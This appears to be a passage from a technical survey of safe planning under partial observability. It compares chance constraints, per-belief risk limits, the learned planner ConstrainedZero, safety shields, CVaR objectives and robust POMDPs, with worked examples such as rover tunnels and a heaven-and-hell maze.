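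Chatterjee and colleagues also constrain something different. They choose a payoff threshold τ and a risk α, and solve

maximise the expected payoff subject to P(payoff < τ) ≤ α

The constraint applies to the total reward from a run, regardless of which states the run passes through. On the power network, closing both switches restores at least 6,000 homes in 95% of storms, so it meets a 6,000-home requirement with α = 0.05. It also feeds power into a damaged line in 10% of storms. Leaving both switches open never damages anything but always misses the 6,000-home requirement.

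A designer can turn the payoff problem into a chance-constrained POMDP by adding the step number and the reward so far to each state, then forbidding final states whose total is below τ. RAO* could in principle solve the result, but the state space would be larger, with a separate copy of each state for every total the agent might have accumulated. An earlier paper, *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, treats the stricter case in which every run must reach the threshold and, unlike RAO*, does not require a fixed number of steps.

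The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues can also randomise its actions. After its simulations have built a tree of successful histories, it solves a linear program over the tree to give each action a probability and each possible observation a share of the permitted risk. When an observation arrives, its share becomes the new risk bound, so the agent can replan at each step without using the same risk allowance twice.

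They tested it on a robot in a maze that can sense nearby walls but does not know its exact position or heading. Some cells contain tasks that may bring a reward or a penalty. The larger version has 67,584 states, and the robot had 5 seconds to plan its first move and a tenth of a second for each later one. With a permitted risk of 41%, randomised policies earned 1,167 on average and deterministic ones 645. In a version with 7,680 states and a permitted risk of 30%, the averages were 696 and 107. Randomising helped much more here than in the Mars path-planning problems. But the permitted risks are far above anything a space agency or a power company would accept, and the tasks were designed as gambles, so the results are weak evidence of how much randomising would earn under a 1% bound.

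### High risk after a bad observation

If the power company relaxes its bound to 0.1, the best policy closes both switches whatever the indicator shows. After a warning, the operator knows that closing B carries an 18% risk of feeding power into a damaged line, nearly twice the bound. The policy still meets the chance constraint because the constraint limits only the average risk over both readings.

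The formula for Δᵢ divides by the probability of the observation, so rare observations get a larger risk allowance. If the remaining allowance is a 2% chance of failure and a particular reading occurs 1% of the time, the allowance after that reading can exceed 1, in which case the agent may take any action, even one that is certain to fail.

The rocky-tunnel rover from Ho and colleagues behaves the same way when it enters tunnel A after a bad reading, at an expected cost of 8 against a limit of 5. In a simplified version of the problem, a good reading lowers the expected cost to 2, and the two readings are equally likely, so the average cost is 5, which meets the limit. Always choosing tunnel A earns 12, while choosing tunnel B from the start earns 10. The optimal policy under the original constraint is therefore to start towards A and continue regardless of the reading.

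If the rover replans after a bad reading with its limit still at 5, it switches to tunnel B and earns less than if it had taken that safe route from the start. The same happened to the rover on soft ground when it replanned with its original bound.

The inconsistency comes from the constraint, since execution risk itself is consistent over time. If two plans take the same first action and one has lower risk after every observation, the recursion guarantees that it also has lower risk at the start. *Bi-directional Value Learning* makes time-consistency an explicit property of its risk measure, which compounds the failure probability of each action.

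The remedy of Ho and colleagues, a limit at every later belief, works by passing on whatever remains of the original one. The rover starts with a limit d on expected future cost, and after each action the limit becomes

d′ = (d − C(b, a)) / γ

where C(b, a) is the expected cost of the action just taken. Dividing by the discount factor γ expresses the remaining limit in terms of the next step. Unlike RAO*'s rule, this one does not involve the probability of the observation. Every reading leaves the agent with the same remaining limit, so low costs after good news cannot pay for high costs after bad news.

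This also simplifies planning in some ways. Ho and colleagues proved that whenever some policy satisfies all the limits, at least one deterministic policy is optimal, so the agent never needs to choose actions at random. Ordinary dynamic programming works once the remaining limit is part of the agent's state. Their algorithm, ARCS, first computes a fallback policy with nearly the lowest possible expected cost. It then grows a tree of histories, prunes any branch whose lowest possible cost exceeds its limit, and stops when it has a policy that satisfies every limit and is close enough to the best reward. On some problems it may never stop, because proving that a policy stays within its limits indefinitely can require an endless search.

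The experiments compared ARCS with two versions of CGCP, a near-optimal planner for ordinary constrained POMDPs. One version followed a fixed policy, and the other replanned at every step. The test problems included the tunnels, the tiger problem (where an agent listens for a tiger before opening one of two doors) and RockSample (where a rover decides which rocks are worth sampling). A run counted as a violation if the remaining limit fell below zero.

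| Problem | CGCP: reward (violations) | CGCP with replanning: reward (violations) | ARCS: reward (no violations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified tunnels | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 |
| Full tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 |
| Tiger | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 |
| RockSample, small | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 |
| RockSample, medium | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 |
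| RockSample, large | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 |

CGCP often violates the cost limit even though its average cost is usually close to the limit or below it. Replanning reduces the violations in most of the problems but eliminates them only in the simplest, where it also halves the reward.

In the simplified tunnels, the stricter constraint lowers the score by exactly 2 points out of 12, or 17%. The losses in the other rows reflect both the constraint and the shortcomings of a new algorithm. Ho and colleagues also ran the planners with a cost limit so high that it had no effect. On the full tunnels and the small RockSample problem, ARCS then matched a leading unconstrained planner, so the 36% and 37% losses there probably come mostly from the constraint. On the medium RockSample problem, ARCS earned 14.9 in five minutes, against 23.9 for the unconstrained planner, so its results can't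 be used to measure the constraint's effect on larger problems. The tiger result is doubtful for the same reason, because ARCS scored −1.4 with the loose limit, against about 1.9 for the other planners.

On the power network, the company could not close B after a warning if a 10% risk limit applied at every later belief. It would restore 8,580 homes on average instead of 9,300, and its overall risk would fall from 10% to 6%.

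However, when observing is optional, a planner with a limit at every belief may earn more by choosing not to observe. A rover without a terrain sensor would keep its belief of 0.5 in rocks, expect a cost of 5 in tunnel A, and be allowed to enter it every time for a reward of 12. With the sensor, it must turn away after a bad reading and can earn at most 10. The rover without the sensor damages its wheels just as often as one that gets a bad reading and drives on, but it never violates the stricter constraint because its belief never rules out the tunnel. An ordinary chance constraint does not create this incentive to avoid observations, because the agent can always ignore a free observation and keep the same failure probability from the start.

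The choice between the two constraints depends on whether the goal is to limit the overall failure rate or the risk that one operator faces after seeing a warning light.

### Probabilistic constraints in continuous spaces

RAO* works with finite lists of states and observations. A robot that measures distances with a laser has a continuum of possible readings, so the tree would have infinitely many branches after a single step. Zhitnikov and Indelman address this case and use a different constraint. Their designer chooses a condition on the agent's belief, such as "the probability of being in a safe state is at least δ", and requires that

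P(the belief satisfies the condition at every step) ≥ 1 − ε

This constraint limits the probability, over the observations the agent might receive, that the agent reaches a belief it considers too dangerous. An ordinary chance constraint averages the risk across those observations. Zhitnikov and Indelman argue that only the first constraint is truly risk-averse.

Suppose any switch the operator closes on the power network must be safe with a probability of at least 0.9. Closing A meets this condition, as does closing B after a clear reading. Closing B after a warning does not, and a warning follows in 23% of the runs that survive the first step. An ordinary bound of 0.1 allows the policy of closing both switches, but that policy would break the new constraint for any ε much below 0.23.

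Satisfying either kind of constraint guarantees a weaker form of the other. If the average probability of being in an unsafe state at a given step is at most 1%, then at most a tenth of the observation sequences can lead to beliefs with a 10% risk at that step, since a larger share would push the average above 1%. Conversely, a condition with δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 keeps the average risk at any one step below about 2%. Beliefs that satisfy the condition contribute at most 1%, and runs that violate it add at most another 1%, even if they all fail. With ε = 0, the condition must hold at every belief the agent can reach. This is close to the remedy of Ho and colleagues, but the condition restricts the danger in each belief separately, while their limit covers all expected future cost.

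The condition can involve any property of the belief. A designer could require the robot's uncertainty about its position to stay below a threshold, or reward the robot for reducing that uncertainty. Standard POMDP rewards cannot express this, because they depend on the state and the planner averages them over the belief.

Planners for continuous spaces have to estimate these probabilities by sampling sequences of observations. Rejecting a bad plan can be quick. If the planner intends to draw 100 sequences and ε is 0.05, it can reject the plan at the sixth violation without examining the rest. Accepting a plan takes more evidence, because even 100 sequences without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of almost 3%. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) finds that existing planners designed to return an answer whenever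 time runs out still do not reliably ensure safety under such constraints, and tries to fix this.

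## Aircraft collision avoidance and carbon storage with a learned planner

Moss and colleagues published ConstrainedZero in 2024 and tested it on three simulated tasks, including aircraft collision avoidance and carbon storage. Unlike RAO*, it accepts continuous observations and learns its heuristics from simulated runs.

The learned planner extends BetaZero, which does not limit the probability of failure. *BetaZero* (Moss, Corso and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method behind AlphaZero, a program known for its success at Go and chess, to problems with hidden states. The method combines a neural network, trained in advance, with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures before each decision and concentrates on the promising ones. In one test, an agent drills holes to decide whether an ore deposit is worth mining. BetaZero used about 850,000 simulations in training and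 100 when planning online, and its average return was 10.7. POMCPOW, a standard planner, averaged 5.4 without heuristics and 9.4 with heuristics designed for the problem. The standard errors are above 2, so BetaZero's learned estimates worked about as well as the hand-written heuristics.

### Learning to predict failure

ConstrainedZero's network takes as input a summary of the belief, such as the mean and standard deviation of each state variable. It outputs the expected reward, the probability of failing before the end of the run, and a probability for each action, which determines what the search tries first.

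Training alternates between simulation and fitting. The planner runs many episodes with the current network and records, at each step, the belief, the action preferences that the search arrived at, the discounted reward that followed, and a label e. The label is 1 if the run failed at that step or later, and 0 otherwise. The planner then retrains the network on these records. For the failure output p, it minimises

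−e log p − (1 − e) log(1 − p)

On average, this loss is smallest when p equals the frequency of failure among runs that passed through beliefs with that summary. But beliefs with the same summary can carry very different risks. Suppose a robot must stop within 1 metre of a target. If it is either 0.9 metres to the left or 0.9 metres to the right, with equal probability, stopping is safe. Under a Gaussian belief with the same mean and standard deviation, there is a 27% chance that the robot is outside the permitted range. The search keeps the full belief, so this problem affects only the network's predictions.

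### Searching with a risk estimate

When the search tries action a from belief b, the model gives the probability p of failing immediately. The network supplies p′, the probability of failing later, at the edge of the tree. The planner combines them as

p ← p + δ(1 − p)p′

and repeats this at each step on the way back to the root. With the discount δ set to 1, the formula has the same shape as RAO*'s recursion for execution risk. The planner also keeps a running average for each action:

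F(b, a) ← F(b, a) + (p − F(b, a)) / N(b, a)

where N(b, a) is the number of times it has tried a from b. It averages the estimated reward Q(b, a) in the same way. To choose what to simulate next, it takes the actions whose F(b, a) is at or below a threshold and picks the one with the highest value of

Q̄(b, a) + c · P(b, a) · √N(b) / (1 + N(b, a))

Here Q̄ is the reward estimate rescaled to between 0 and 1, P is the network's action probability, N(b) is the number of visits to the belief, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions with high P that the search has rarely tried. The final decision uses the same threshold.

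A fixed threshold can leave the planner with no permitted action. ConstrainedZero therefore gives every belief its own threshold Δ(b), which starts at the target Δ₀ and changes whenever the planner updates a risk estimate:

Δ(b) ← Δ(b) + η(err − Δ₀)

The term err is 1 if F(b, a) is above the current threshold and 0 if it is not, and η sets the size of the step. The planner then clips Δ(b) to lie between the lowest and highest risk estimates among the actions it has tried. The threshold it applies is

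Δ′(b) = max{Δ₀, Δ(b)}

so it can be looser than the target but never stricter.

Suppose the target is 1%, and the planner has tried three actions with estimated risks of 0.4%, 3% and 8%. With η = 0.00001, as in the published results, a single update after the 3% action raises the threshold from 1% to 1.00099%. It would take about 2,000 such updates to admit that action. But if the 0.4% action were unavailable, clipping would raise the threshold to 3% at once. With a step this small, most of the loosening must come from clipping. The planner therefore accepts the least risky action it has found when nothing meets the target. This is a sensible fallback because an aircraft in flight has to do something, but it means the planner doesn't enforce the bound in the situations where it is hardest to meet.

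### Results on three tasks

In LightDark, a standard test problem, an agent moves up or down a line and must stop within 1 unit of the origin. It observes its position accurately only near a light 10 units away, so it has to travel away from the goal to find out where it is. Stopping anywhere else counts as failure.

The collision avoidance task is modelled on ACAS X, a warning system for aircraft. The agent can change its vertical rate by 5 m/s in either direction or keep it unchanged, and it receives a penalty of 1 for a first alert or for reversing an earlier instruction. The agent fails if the vertical separation is 50 or less when the two aircraft meet.

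In the carbon storage task, the agent injects carbon dioxide into porous rock whose shape is only roughly known. It can drill, take measurements for a small penalty, change the injection rate or stop the project. It earns a reward for the gas it traps, and any leak is a failure.

| Task | Bound | Failure rate | Return | Failure rate without adaptation | Return without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
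| LightDark | 0.01 | 0.01 | 13.07 | 0.66 | 27.47 |
| Collision avoidance | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.74 | 0.03 | −1.00 |
| Carbon storage | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.62 | 0.69 | 6.18 |

Each figure is an average over 100 simulated runs. The returns don't include any penalty for failure, so a planner that usually fails can have the higher return.

In LightDark, a correct stop is worth 100 before discounting. ConstrainedZero's successful runs earned only about 13 each, because the trip to the light takes time and the reward is discounted. Without adaptation, the 34% of runs that succeeded earned about 81 each, so the agent must have stopped after a few steps, while still very unsure of its position.

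Moss and colleagues attribute the difference to the fixed threshold, which does not depend on the outcomes of the agent's actions. A more specific cause may be their formula for choosing an action, which multiplies the score of any action whose estimated risk is above the threshold by zero. If every action is above it, they all tie, and neither reward nor risk affects the choice. This probably happens often early in training, when the risk estimates are still poor.

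In the collision task, tree search without the network scored exactly 0 and failed in 32% of runs. A score of 0 means that it never issued an alert, so about a third of the simulated encounters end in a near-collision when the aircraft does nothing. Without adaptation, the full planner scored −1.00 in every run, which is the penalty for a single immediate alert. ConstrainedZero had no near-collisions and a smaller average penalty.

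The carbon storage results depend most on training the network. Without the network, the search chose actions that leaked gas in every run. The trained network's action probabilities without search gave a leak rate of 6% and a return of 2.45, so the search added little at decision time.

### A constraint compared with a penalty

BetaZero can discourage failure only by subtracting a penalty from the reward. For LightDark, Moss and colleagues trained it with penalties from 10 to 1,000, using the same network and search settings as for ConstrainedZero. Each penalty produced a different trade-off between safety and return, and ConstrainedZero achieved a better trade-off than all of them. It also reached the 1% target without a search for the right penalty.

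That search is slow with a learned planner because the network learns values that include the penalty and must be retrained whenever the penalty changes. In the earlier BetaZero experiments, training took about 46 minutes for LightDark and more than six hours for the ore problem. Trying ten penalties on the ore problem would therefore take over two and a half days.

ConstrainedZero still needs some tuning. When Moss and colleagues varied the step size η on LightDark, larger values loosened the threshold faster and produced higher returns but more failures. They chose a small value because it made training more stable. A badly chosen η can produce a planner that exceeds the stated bound.

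### What the adaptive threshold guarantees

The adaptation rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method for keeping prediction intervals accurate as data change. Moss and colleagues cite a proof by the method's inventors, Gibbs and Candès, that the threshold converges to the target, but they concede that the planner may deviate from the target because its estimates are approximate.

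The convergence result is weaker than it sounds. Ignoring clipping, adding up N updates at one belief gives

share of updates with err = 1 is Δ₀ + (total change in Δ(b)) / (ηN)

As N grows, the last term vanishes and the share approaches Δ₀. This share measures how often a risk estimate exceeds the threshold during the search, not how often the agent fails. Convergence is slow. With η = 0.00001, guaranteeing a share within one percentage point of the target takes about 10 million updates at a single belief.

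The risk formula adds another approximation, because Moss and colleagues derive it by assuming that failing now and failing later are independent events. The assumption does no harm in LightDark or collision avoidance, where failure can occur only at the final step and there is no later risk to combine. In carbon storage, a hidden flaw in the rock could cause leaks at several steps, and the formula would then overestimate the total risk, erring on the side of caution. A discount δ below 1 biases the estimate downward.

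ConstrainedZero also has no running risk budget like the one Huang and colleagues gave their self-driving vehicles. A carbon storage project that took a 3% risk of leaking last month can therefore take another 5% risk from today.

### How much 100 runs can establish

The experiments could make up for the missing guarantee if there were enough of them. An exact 95% binomial confidence interval gives the range of true failure rates compatible with an observed number of failures.

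| Task | Bound | Failures in 100 runs | Compatible true failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 1% | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Collision avoidance | 1% | 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| Carbon storage | 5% | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |

None of these results establishes that the planner meets its bound. A planner with a true failure rate of 3% would have about a one-in-five chance of failing at most once in 100 runs. The published standard error for collision avoidance is 0.00, but the usual formula gives zero whenever there are no failures, even if there were few runs.

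The evidence for adaptation is much stronger in LightDark and carbon storage than in collision avoidance. The failure rates of 66% in LightDark and 69% in carbon storage are far outside the intervals above. In collision avoidance, one planner failed three times and the other never failed. If the two were equally safe, all three failures would fall to the same planner about a quarter of the time.

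Showing at 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs with no failures. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995, and below 0.01% almost 30,000. A planner whose failure rate is close to the limit needs many more runs, because some of them will fail. Even if the true rate is 0.5%, about 2,000 runs are needed for an 80% chance of confirming that it is below 1%. A planner that fails at exactly the permitted rate can never pass such a test reliably, so maximising reward right up to the limit makes it hard to verify that the planner stays within it.

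More simulations would show whether the planner meets its bound in the simulator, but not whether it would do so in the air or underground. ConstrainedZero uses the same model for training, planning and testing. If position errors were 1.5 times as large as that model assumes, a 1% risk would become several times higher, as in the simplified Mars landing. In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman make the related criticism that because the network learns offline, the error caused by differences between simulated and real data is unknown.

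### Planners since 2024

Their own planner, published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025, applies the safety condition from their earlier work to every belief in the search tree instead of using a learned risk estimate. When the search samples a belief that breaks the condition, the planner deletes the action that led to it and corrects the reward estimates higher in the tree. The planner can therefore stop at any time and return an action whose sampled consequences all meet the condition.

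This guarantee covers only the observations sampled so far. To reduce this gap, the planner also checks the belief it predicts before each observation arrives. If that belief violates the condition, at least one possible observation must lead to a belief that also violates it, even if the search has not sampled that observation. Zhitnikov and Indelman proved that a version of the method converges exponentially as the search continues.

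Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) handle safety outside the tree search. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, they use separate controllers for reaching the goal, gathering information and staying safe. The safety controller represents the belief by thousands of sampled states, called particles, and adjusts each command only as much as needed to keep nearly all particles out of danger. In a version of LightDark where the best measurements are available right beside the forbidden zone, the system stayed safe in all 100 runs and reached the goal in 99. Tree-search planners with expected-cost limits stayed safe in 35% to 86% of runs, depending on the planner and its time step. Vahs and colleagues did not test ConstrainedZero.

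Their formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. If the safety controller allows a risk of δ between one measurement and the next, the probability of staying safe over M measurements is at least (1 − δ)^M. For a 1% risk and 50 measurements, this lower bound is 61%. In another test, where a robot finds its position by bumping into walls, Vahs and colleagues had to allow a 10% risk per interval because the robot's initial position was so uncertain that it would not otherwise move. The guaranteed probability of safety over the 50 measurements of a ten-second run is then about 0.5%, although at least 87% of the runs were safe at every setting they tried.

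A 99% guarantee over 50 measurements would need a risk allowance of about 0.02% per interval and at least 4,975 particles. That many particles is computationally feasible, since the system ran on a real robot with 8,000 and updated its safety controls 50 times a second. The guarantee also assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, that a safe command always exists, and that a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one.

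Several planners from 2026 replace the failure bound with CVaR, the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) adapts three standard planners to this objective and proves error bounds for one of them that hold after a finite number of simulations. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies CVaR only to the cost of the current step, so an ordinary planner only has to change how it calculates costs. Its error bound covers all the error between the true POMDP and the sampled estimate. Both methods make an agent more cautious, but neither lets a designer require a failure probability of at most 1%.

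A shield blocks unsafe actions before an agent can take them. Classical shields rule out failure entirely and block no more actions than necessary. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield cannot preserve both guarantees once some probability of failure is acceptable, even when the agent sees the state. For hidden states, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) finds that existing shields address only safety with probability one over an unlimited run.

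Planners without safety constraints can look much further ahead. Kim and Kurniawati (2025) tested the planner from *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* on a helicopter emergency in Corsica that takes about 150 planning steps. They proved that the planner's performance loss depends on the average sampling error rather than the largest, which matters because a search this deep can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible futures.

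Guarantees for agents that do not know their model so far have other restrictions. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) treats the transition probabilities as unknown and limits the probability that total cost exceeds a budget, but its agent sees the state. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* produces a fixed sequence of controls from a known starting point, so the robot does not revise its plan as observations arrive.

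*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) comes closer because it addresses both a hidden state and an unknown model. It treats a window of recent history as if it were the state and gives guarantees on reward and expected cost after a finite amount of learning. The expected cost can represent a failure probability. But the agent learns only by interacting with its environment, so it may have to cause collisions or leaks to learn which actions lead to them.

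## The heaven-and-hell maze with a sensor of unknown accuracy

An agent that can't risk learning from collisions or leaks can plan in advance for a range of possible models. *Robust partially observable Markov decision process* (Osogami, 2015) shows how to compute the policy with the best worst-case expected reward when the state is hidden. Earlier methods for POMDPs with uncertain probabilities computed a policy that was optimal under an arbitrary one of those models or under the most favourable one.

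The test problem is a maze with two exits, heaven and hell, and at the start each is equally likely to be on the left. A sign elsewhere in the maze shows which exit is heaven, but the agent sometimes misreads it. The reward is −1 for each move, 1 for reaching heaven and −10 for entering hell. The nominal error rate is 10%, and the true rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.1/κ. A smaller κ widens this range, which reflects less confidence in the nominal rate.

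κ must be at most 1. The paper prints the condition κ > 1 where it defines such sets in general, which must be a slip. It would hold every probability below its nominal value, and the probabilities could then never add up to 1.

### When the sign is worth the trip

Suppose visiting the sign adds two moves and both exits are equally far away. The calculations here ignore discounting and the moves that every route includes.

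An agent that picks an exit without reading the sign expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5. If the sign has an error rate of e, an agent that reads it and follows it expects

−2 + (1 − e) × 1 + e × (−10) = −1 − 11e

The trip is worthwhile as long as this is above −4.5, which requires an error rate below about 32%. A longer detour lowers that threshold. If the detour added four moves, the error rate would have to be below 14%, and if it added six, even a perfect sign would not be worth reading.

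The robust planner assumes the highest error rate in its set:

| κ | Highest error rate | Worst-case value of reading | Robust choice | Highest chance of entering hell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −2.1 | Read the sign | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | −3.2 | Read the sign | 20% |
| 0.33 | 30% | −4.3 | Read the sign | 30% |
| 0.25 | 40% | −5.4 | Guess | 50% |

In the bottom row, robustness lowers nominal performance by 2.4 points, because the agent guesses and earns −4.5 when reading would have earned −2.1 under the nominal model.

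The robust policy in that row, guessing, is also more dangerous than following the sign. An agent that guesses enters hell 50% of the time, compared with at most 40% for one that follows the sign, under any model in the set. The robust planner still guesses because saving two moves outweighs a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing 11 points. A planner required to keep the probability of entering hell at or below 40% under every model in the set would have to read the sign.

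### The robust Bellman equation

For longer problems, Osogami extends the usual backward calculation. Let p(s′, o | s, a) be the probability of moving to state s′ and observing o after action a in state s, which combines T and Z. With Vₙ(b) as the best worst-case value from belief b at step n, the robust Bellman equation is

Vₙ(b) = max over a, min over p, of Σₛ b(s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Σₒ p(s′, o | s, a) Vₙ₊₁(b′) ]

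It describes a game in which the agent chooses an action, then an imaginary opponent chooses the least favourable probabilities in the set. The next belief b′ comes from Bayes' rule with the opponent's choice of p.

That last detail could make the equation's value too high, because the agent seems to learn which model the opponent picked. Suppose reading the sign carries no penalty, but someone may have mounted it back to front. It is then wrong either 10% or 90% of the time, whichever exit is heaven. An agent that knew the error rate would follow the sign or do the opposite, with an expected reward of −0.1 in both cases. The equation would therefore return −0.1, but the agent doesn't know which way the sign faces and can guarantee an expected reward of at most −4.5.

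The error disappears if the set also contains every rate between 10% and 90%. The opponent then picks 50%, which makes the sign useless, and the equation gives −4.5. In general, the uncertainty set has to be convex, meaning it includes every mixture of any two of its models. A minimax theorem then guarantees that the agent can do as well by committing to a plan before the opponent chooses as by responding afterwards.

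The same theorem keeps the value function convex in the belief, which most POMDP algorithms rely on. Suppose that after each observation o the agent follows a plan worth αₒ(s′) from hidden state s′. Once the maximum over plans comes before the minimum over models, the value of action a becomes

max over plans of Σₛ b(s) [ R(s, a) + γ min over p of Σₛ′ Σₒ p(s′, o | s, a) αₒ(s′) ]

The expression in square brackets does not depend on the belief b, provided the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state separately. Each plan therefore gives a linear function of b, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. Without the swap, the value would be a minimum of convex functions, which need not be convex.

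In the maze with κ = 0.5, only three plans need to be compared. Let b be the belief that heaven is on the left. Going left is worth 11b − 10, going right is worth 1 − 11b, and reading the sign is worth −3.2 at any belief. Reading is best when b is between 0.38 and 0.62. Under the nominal model, where reading is worth −2.1, the range is 0.28 to 0.72. A planner that accounts for uncertainty about the sensor's accuracy therefore needs less prior evidence to skip the reading.

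Larger problems can require infinitely many plans, because the minimax theorem lets the agent mix plans at random. Osogami therefore uses point-based value iteration, which keeps only the best plan for each belief in a finite list. For each of those beliefs and each action, the planner solves

minimise Σₒ U(o) subject to U(o) ≥ Σₛ Σₛ′ b(s) p(s′, o | s, a) α(s′) for every stored plan α

The minimisation chooses p from the uncertainty set, and the constraint requires U(o) to be at least the value of the agent's best response to o, weighted by the probability of o. At b = 0.5 in the maze, the minimum occurs at an error rate of 20%. U is then −0.6 for each reading of the sign, for a total of −1.2, and subtracting 2 for the two extra moves gives −3.2. If linear inequalities define the uncertainty set, the minimisation is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

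Osogami chose which beliefs to include by combining this step with a search that maintains upper and lower bounds on the value. Any single model in the set provides an upper bound, since the worst case over the set cannot have a higher value. The solver found a robust policy for his maze in 24 seconds.

### Updating the belief with a pessimistic model

After each observation, the robust agent solves the same optimisation, takes the probabilities that minimise its value, and uses them in Bayes' rule. If the sign points left and κ = 0.5, the agent's belief that heaven is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.8, compared with 0.9 under the nominal model.

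This belief poorly describes what the agent has reason to think, because it depends on the rewards as well as the evidence. Suppose a vehicle drives forward in fog and slides to the left with a nominal probability of 0.1, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If there is a cliff on the left, the worst-case model uses 0.2, so the vehicle's belief that it has slid left is 0.2. If the cliff is on the right instead, the belief is 0 after the same move and the same information, because the worst case is that the vehicle never slides left.

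A robust belief is therefore unsuitable for reporting the vehicle's position to an operator. It is also risky to use in a chance constraint. The model that minimises reward may not be the one that maximises the probability of failure, so the execution risk calculated from this belief could be too low.

An agent that assumes its sensor is less accurate can end up gathering more information or less. Suppose the agent is already at the sign and can look at it as often as it likes, losing 0.2 points per look, with independent errors. At an error rate of 10%, its best plan is to keep looking until one exit is ahead by two readings, which takes 2.4 looks on average. At 20%, it should wait for a lead of three, which takes 4.8 looks on average. At 45%, it should look once and then go to an exit, because further looks would lose more points than they would be expected to gain.

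The agent also never learns how accurate the sensor is. Even if the sign had been right 90 of the last 100 times, the planner would still assume an error rate of 20% the next time, unless the designer narrowed the set. An agent with a prior over models could learn from that record, and Osogami expects the two approaches to complement each other.

### Worst-case models and CVaR

The limit p̂/κ is closely related to conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of cases. In *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012), Osogami considered uncertainty sets in which each probability can rise to at most 1/α times its nominal value, so α plays the role of κ.

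For example, suppose an action leads to a reward of 0, 4 or 10, and α = 0.25:

| Reward | Nominal probability | Highest permitted probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

The worst-case model assigns the lowest reward as much probability as allowed, then does the same for the next lowest until the probabilities sum to 1. Its expected reward is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The CVaR under the nominal model is the average reward over the worst 25% of cases. These are the 10% with a reward of 0 and another 15% with a reward of 4, so the average is (0.15 × 4)/0.25, which is also 2.4.

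The two calculations always agree for a single random outcome, so a designer who can't say how wrong the probabilities are can instead decide what share of bad cases the agent should plan for. The rule can be severe. In this example, the planner completely ignores the most likely reward, which has a nominal probability of 70%.

Osogami offers a milder version that averages CVaR at several levels. Weighting the 25% CVaR and the ordinary mean of 7.8 equally gives 5.1. In the corresponding worst-case model, the reward of 10 still has a probability of 0.35.

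Over several steps, the worst case corresponds to applying CVaR at each step, which differs from the CVaR of the total. Suppose a loss occurs only if two successive steps both go wrong, each with a nominal probability of 10%. With α = 0.5, the opponent can double the probability at each step, which raises the chance of a loss from 1% to 4%. Applying CVaR to the total loss at the same level raises it only to 2%. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that the CVaR of a total cost equals the expected cost under the worst model errors within a given budget. In this example, the budget allows a factor of two for the whole run, while the step-by-step rule allows a factor of two at each step and so, over ten steps, could make a sufficiently rare chain of events 1,024 times as likely.

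Osogami proved the 2012 result for agents that see their state. The maze shows why it doesn't carry over directly to the CVaR of the total reward when the state is hidden. With κ = 0.25, the robust agent guesses an exit, because guessing is worth −4.5 and reading the sign is worth −5.4. An agent that maximised the CVaR of its total reward at 25% would read the sign. Reading is still worth −5.4 to that agent, but guessing is worth −10, because hell accounts for all of the worst quarter of cases. The robust rule lets the opponent change the sensor's error rate but still averages over the location of heaven, whereas CVaR treats both kinds of uncertainty the same way.

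An agent can apply both forms of caution together. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) study robust POMDPs where the agent maximises CVaR, or another measure that depends only on the distribution of the total reward, under the worst model. They prove that these problems are equivalent to two-player games with limited information, so methods for one also work for the other. Over a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can decide whether the agent can guarantee a given CVaR, but the problem is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general method is very unlikely. No algorithm can decide this in every case for an undiscounted total over an unlimited run, but if later rewards are discounted, the value can be approximated as closely as desired.

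*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* also applies CVaR step by step, but to problems where the model is known and the state is hidden.

### Solvers for larger problems

Osogami's method works on beliefs, so it scales poorly to problems with many states. Solvers from 2020 and 2021 instead searched for finite-state controllers, which have a small number of memory nodes. The current node and observation determine the next node and either the next action or a probability for each action. The maze needs three nodes, one for the time before reading the sign and one for each possible reading. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (2024) describes how these solvers found good controllers, first with quadratic programming and later with sequential convex programming. Both methods require the designer to fix the number of nodes in advance.

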